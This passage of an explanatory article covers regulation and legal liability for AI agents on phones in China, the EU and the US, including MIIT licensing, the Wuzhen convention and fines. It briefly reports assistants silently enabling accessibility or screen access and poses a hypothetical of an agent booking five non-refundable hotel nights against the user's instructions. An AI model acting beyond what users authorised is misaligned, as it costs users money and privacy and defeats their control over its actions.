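Another measure will probably affect phone makers sooner. Phones need a network access licence from MIIT before they can be sold in China, and on 6 November 2026 the ministry published a notice on devices with preinstalled agents. The notice covers phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). 人民网's *手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) compared the change to requiring the agents to get a certificate before they start work.

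MIIT wants to manage more strictly how agents use permissions, communicate, protect data, respect users' rights and carry out tasks. It will add risk assessment and improve the testing of devices before they are licensed. This testing gives the ministry more control over manufacturers than any guideline does, because a phone that fails cannot be sold. It could also catch assistants that turn on the accessibility service without telling anyone, as some have done, if the laboratories check for this.

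An update can completely change an approved assistant, so the notice requires a manufacturer that upgrades an agent on phones already in use to draw up a plan, have experts assess it and seek opinions before offering the upgrade to users. This requirement may not cover every change. An assistant like Doubao relies on a model in the cloud, which its developer can replace without sending anything to the phone, and the requirement would apply only if that counts as an upgrade.

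MIIT also wants to encourage app developers to declare whether agents may call their apps. This would give developers an official way to refuse, and it brings MIIT closer to dual authorization than to the software association's October standard. However, "encourage" (推动) is weaker than "require", and Xinhua does not report what an agent may do when a developer has declared nothing. ByteDance's procedure and T/SIA 050-2025 differ on that point.

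Control over manufacturers also has limits. Agents that people install themselves, or that work through a website, do not need the phone's licence in the same way. For downloaded agents, MIIT asks for better management of distribution, including versions suited to each device model.

### Strict rules for some sectors, self-assessment for the rest

The Implementation Opinions sort agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. For sensitive sectors and key industries, CAC and the responsible regulator decide which uses to permit. In accordance with existing laws and standards, they can also require filing (the provider registers the agent with the authorities), testing against security requirements, and recalls of faulty products. For software, a recall would presumably mean disabling the product or forcing a repair.

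For everyday uses, the issuers rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. They also propose voluntary credit ratings for companies in the agent business. A company that hid a product's defects or lured users into spending could get a bad rating, but only if it took part, so the ratings are a weak deterrent to the companies most likely to do these things.

The issuers don't list the sensitive sectors. Healthcare and the other fields for which they want mandatory standards are obvious candidates. Geopolitechs also expects stricter treatment for finance, government services, the courts and energy. The safety guide that Xinhuanet and CAICT published in June gives some idea of what that might involve. In finance, a person must review every operation that moves money. In government, data must stay within the organization's own systems. In medicine, an agent's advice cannot replace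 a licensed doctor, as 曹 and 向 reported.

The guide is not binding, but it includes methods for grading a product, including reviews of documents and settings and simulated attacks. A hospital could require a certain grade when it buys an agent, which would make a voluntary grade a condition of the contract. Xinhuanet has an interest in the guide, which recommends building in authoritative sources of knowledge and uses Xinhua's own material as the example.

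Sorting by sector works well for an agent that approves loans but badly for a general assistant, which may play music, pay a hospital bill and submit a tax form within the same hour. The assistant's label for everyday use would cover some sensitive acts. Regulators could instead grade each act, as the software association does in its annexes, but then the assistant has to detect when it has moved from one tier to another.

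Local authorities are still working out how to apply the tiers. In October 2026 Beijing's municipal government promised to explore tiered supervision of agents, according to 科技日报's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026). The city's internet regulator has also accepted filings for the phone assistants of Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao. These are probably the filings China has required of public generative AI services since 2023, which mostly cover content and training data. A filed assistant has therefore not necessarily passed a check of its permissions.

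The full text of the Opinions, in Geopolitechs' translation, contains no effective date and no penalties. It ends with a promise that the three issuing bodies will coordinate the work and monitor progress. Some commentators say the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026, but they have most likely confused them with the interim measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect that day.

The difference affects what companies do. In early July, 第一财经 reported that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had taken their agent functions offline at the same time, and that users complained about the blanket removal. The functions were probably the ones that let users create characters and chat with them, and the date suggests that the companies were preparing for the new measures. Companies don't seem to have responded in a comparable way to the Opinions in May.

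### The Wuzhen convention

The Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which CAICT and 19 other organizations launched in Wuzhen in November 2026, contains eight commitments, according to ChinaTechNews:

- build systems for trust in agents
- build shared infrastructure to connect them
- make agents from different developers work together
- strengthen security
- improve internal governance
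- protect users' data and rights
- bring agents into manufacturing and commerce
- widen access to the technology

About half of these concern safety in some way, and the others are closer to an industrial programme. A company could meet several of them by selling more agents. None is as easy to check as a rule that an agent must hand control to the user for payments.

The founders promised to be the first to carry out the commitments and to accept oversight by industry associations and the public. ChinaTechNews mentions no inspections, deadlines or sanctions. The public can't see much of how a company develops its agents, so its oversight will mostly consist of complaints after something has gone wrong. The associations are better placed to supervise companies, but those companies are often their own members.

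There is no public evidence yet that the signatories keep the pledge or that anyone checks, though after one month this means little. CAICT's terminal laboratory has released M-ARC, a tool for finding security risks in agents on phones, which could be used for checking. If CAICT tested the founding companies' products with it and published each company's results, the risk to their reputations would give the convention real force. Tests by an outside laboratory would be more convincing, because CAICT launched the convention with these companies.

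### Enforcement so far

No Chinese regulator appears to have published a penalty against a company because its agent exceeded its permissions. The nearest figures come from Beijing's 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, in which the city acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and removed 92,800 pieces of content, according to 科技日报. The campaign shows that the authorities can act on a large scale, but the newspaper's report doesn't connect any of the cases with agents' permissions, and such campaigns usually target what people publish.

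The Nanfang test of six phones would have been a natural starting point for enforcement. Turning on screen access without telling the user is hard to reconcile with the PIPL, regardless of the voluntary standards. MIIT would not have needed a new power, because it has for years named apps that collect too much data and ordered changes. Regulators may have dealt with the manufacturers privately or preferred to leave a young industry alone. Geopolitechs describes the general approach as deploying first and governing along the way.

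For now, other companies do more to restrain agents than the state does. Tencent and the banks blocked the first Doubao phone within days from using their apps. Such enforcement is quick, but app owners decide what it protects, and that may not be the user.

### Fines in Europe and guidance in America

The EU AI Act has three levels of fines for companies, and in each case the maximum is the higher of two figures:

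- €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation
- €15 million or 3 per cent for breaking most other duties, including those on high-risk systems
- €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities incorrect information

The lower of the two figures applies to small companies. Providers of general-purpose models face the €15 million or 3 per cent maximum under a separate article.

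Few of these large sums currently relate to an agent's permissions. The EU has postponed the duty of human oversight, which would not cover a shopping assistant anyway. Privacy law is the more immediate risk in both Europe and China. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, and the PIPL allows up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent in serious cases. On paper, a Chinese company whose agent uploads too many screenshots could be fined a higher percentage of turnover at home than in Europe.

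In the United States, ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked in January 2026 for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents, with responses due by 9 March. The resulting guidance will be voluntary, and NIST has no power to fine anyone.

Voluntary American guidance gains force in much the same ways as Chinese guidance. A company that claims to follow NIST's framework but doesn't may be deceiving consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission can pursue. Texas's AI law gives a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI. The main difference is that Chinese officials have announced that some of their guidance will become mandatory, while there is no such plan for NIST's. Any binding federal rule would have to come from Congress or a regulator.

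### When an agent exceeds its authority in China

Fines go to the state, so they don't compensate a user who has lost money. Zhao Zhiguo, formerly MIIT's chief engineer, said that when agents sign contracts and make transactions by themselves, it is still unsettled who is responsible and how the law should classify acts beyond the agent's authority. Zhao wants separate duties for agents' developers, deployers and operators, 经济日报 reported.

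Existing law gives some answers for cases such as an AI assistant booking five non-refundable nights at a Suzhou hotel when the user asked for one night for under 600 yuan.

The hotel has a strong claim to its money. China's E-Commerce Law makes a contract binding on the party that used an automated system to conclude it, and the hotel could not have known what she had told her phone. She could ask a court to cancel the booking for serious misunderstanding, but most people would not go to court over 2,400 yuan, especially since she would have to act within 90 days and might owe the hotel compensation.

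She might then turn to the company behind the assistant. The company's user agreement probably limits its liability to her, although the Civil Code voids standard terms that unreasonably exclude a company's own liability. Outside the contract, her chances depend on whether the law treats the assistant as a product or a service. The maker of a defective product is liable for the harm the product causes even if the maker was careful, while a service provider is normally liable only if it was at fault.

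Chinese courts tend to hold companies liable for harm caused by software only if the companies were at fault. In an early case in December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a user who had sued for 9,999 yuan after a chatbot gave him false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The judges held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise, that the company had not used it to make one, and that generative AI is a service. They found that the company was not at fault because it had warned users about errors and taken reasonable technical steps. In 2026 the Supreme People's Court also took a fault-based approach to software in its opinion on AI cases.

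In the hotel's claim, the assistant's words bind the woman because she gave it the job of making a booking. In the Hangzhou case, the chatbot's words bound nobody, because the company never gave it the job of offering money.

The fault-based approach protects developers from paying for every mistake their models make, which is reasonable because nobody can build a model that makes none. But it leaves the woman to prove carelessness in a system she can't inspect, using company logs that she may not be able to get.

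The voluntary texts may also matter most here. To decide whether the company was careless, a court needs some idea of what a careful company does, and the standards and guides supply one. T/SIA 065-2025 leaves payments to the user. If the assistant paid for the five nights without asking, her lawyer could argue that the company ignored a known precaution. The company could answer that the payment association allows autonomous payments, and a judge would have to choose between the two texts.

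The user is better off in two situations. If the agent leaks her personal information, the PIPL requires the company to prove that it was not at fault. If the agent came built into a phone or a car, she could argue that the whole device is a defective product, which would make the maker liable even if it was not at fault. That argument is strongest when somebody gets hurt, for instance because an agent unlocked a door, and weakest when she has only overpaid for a hotel.

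### Liability in Europe and the United States

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of defective software liable without fault. The woman would not have to show that anybody was careless, and a court could presume the defect if the technical complexity made it too hard for her to prove. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

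She still could not recover the price of the hotel, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. It would apply if an agent wiped her family photos, but not if it deleted a signed contract from an office mailbox, because the directive excludes data that people use for work. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who contributes to a program like OpenClaw is not liable under it, but a company that sells the program as part of a product can be. For losses outside the directive, Europeans depend on national contract and tort law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault in AI cases easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

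American law on AI agents is mostly state law that predates them. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did, so the hotel would have a good claim in the United States too. The act lets an individual undo a mistake made when dealing with a seller's automated system if the system gave no chance to correct it. Its drafters had in mind a shopper who mistypes, so a court would have to decide whether a mistake by the shopper's AI agent counts as the shopper's own.

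Against the developer, she would rely on the contract or on negligence, which again requires fault. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. She must still prove the rest of her case.

US federal rules on electronic payments from bank accounts could leave a user whose AI agent overspends worse off than a victim of theft. The rules limit a customer's losses from unauthorized transfers, but a transfer generally does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave someone the means of access and that person exceeded the customer's permission. It counts only if the customer had already told the bank that the person may no longer make payments. This provision refers to a person, so it is uncertain whether it covers an AI agent or the company that runs it. If it does,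 a user who gives an agent her bank login bears the loss when it overspends, at least until she notifies the bank.
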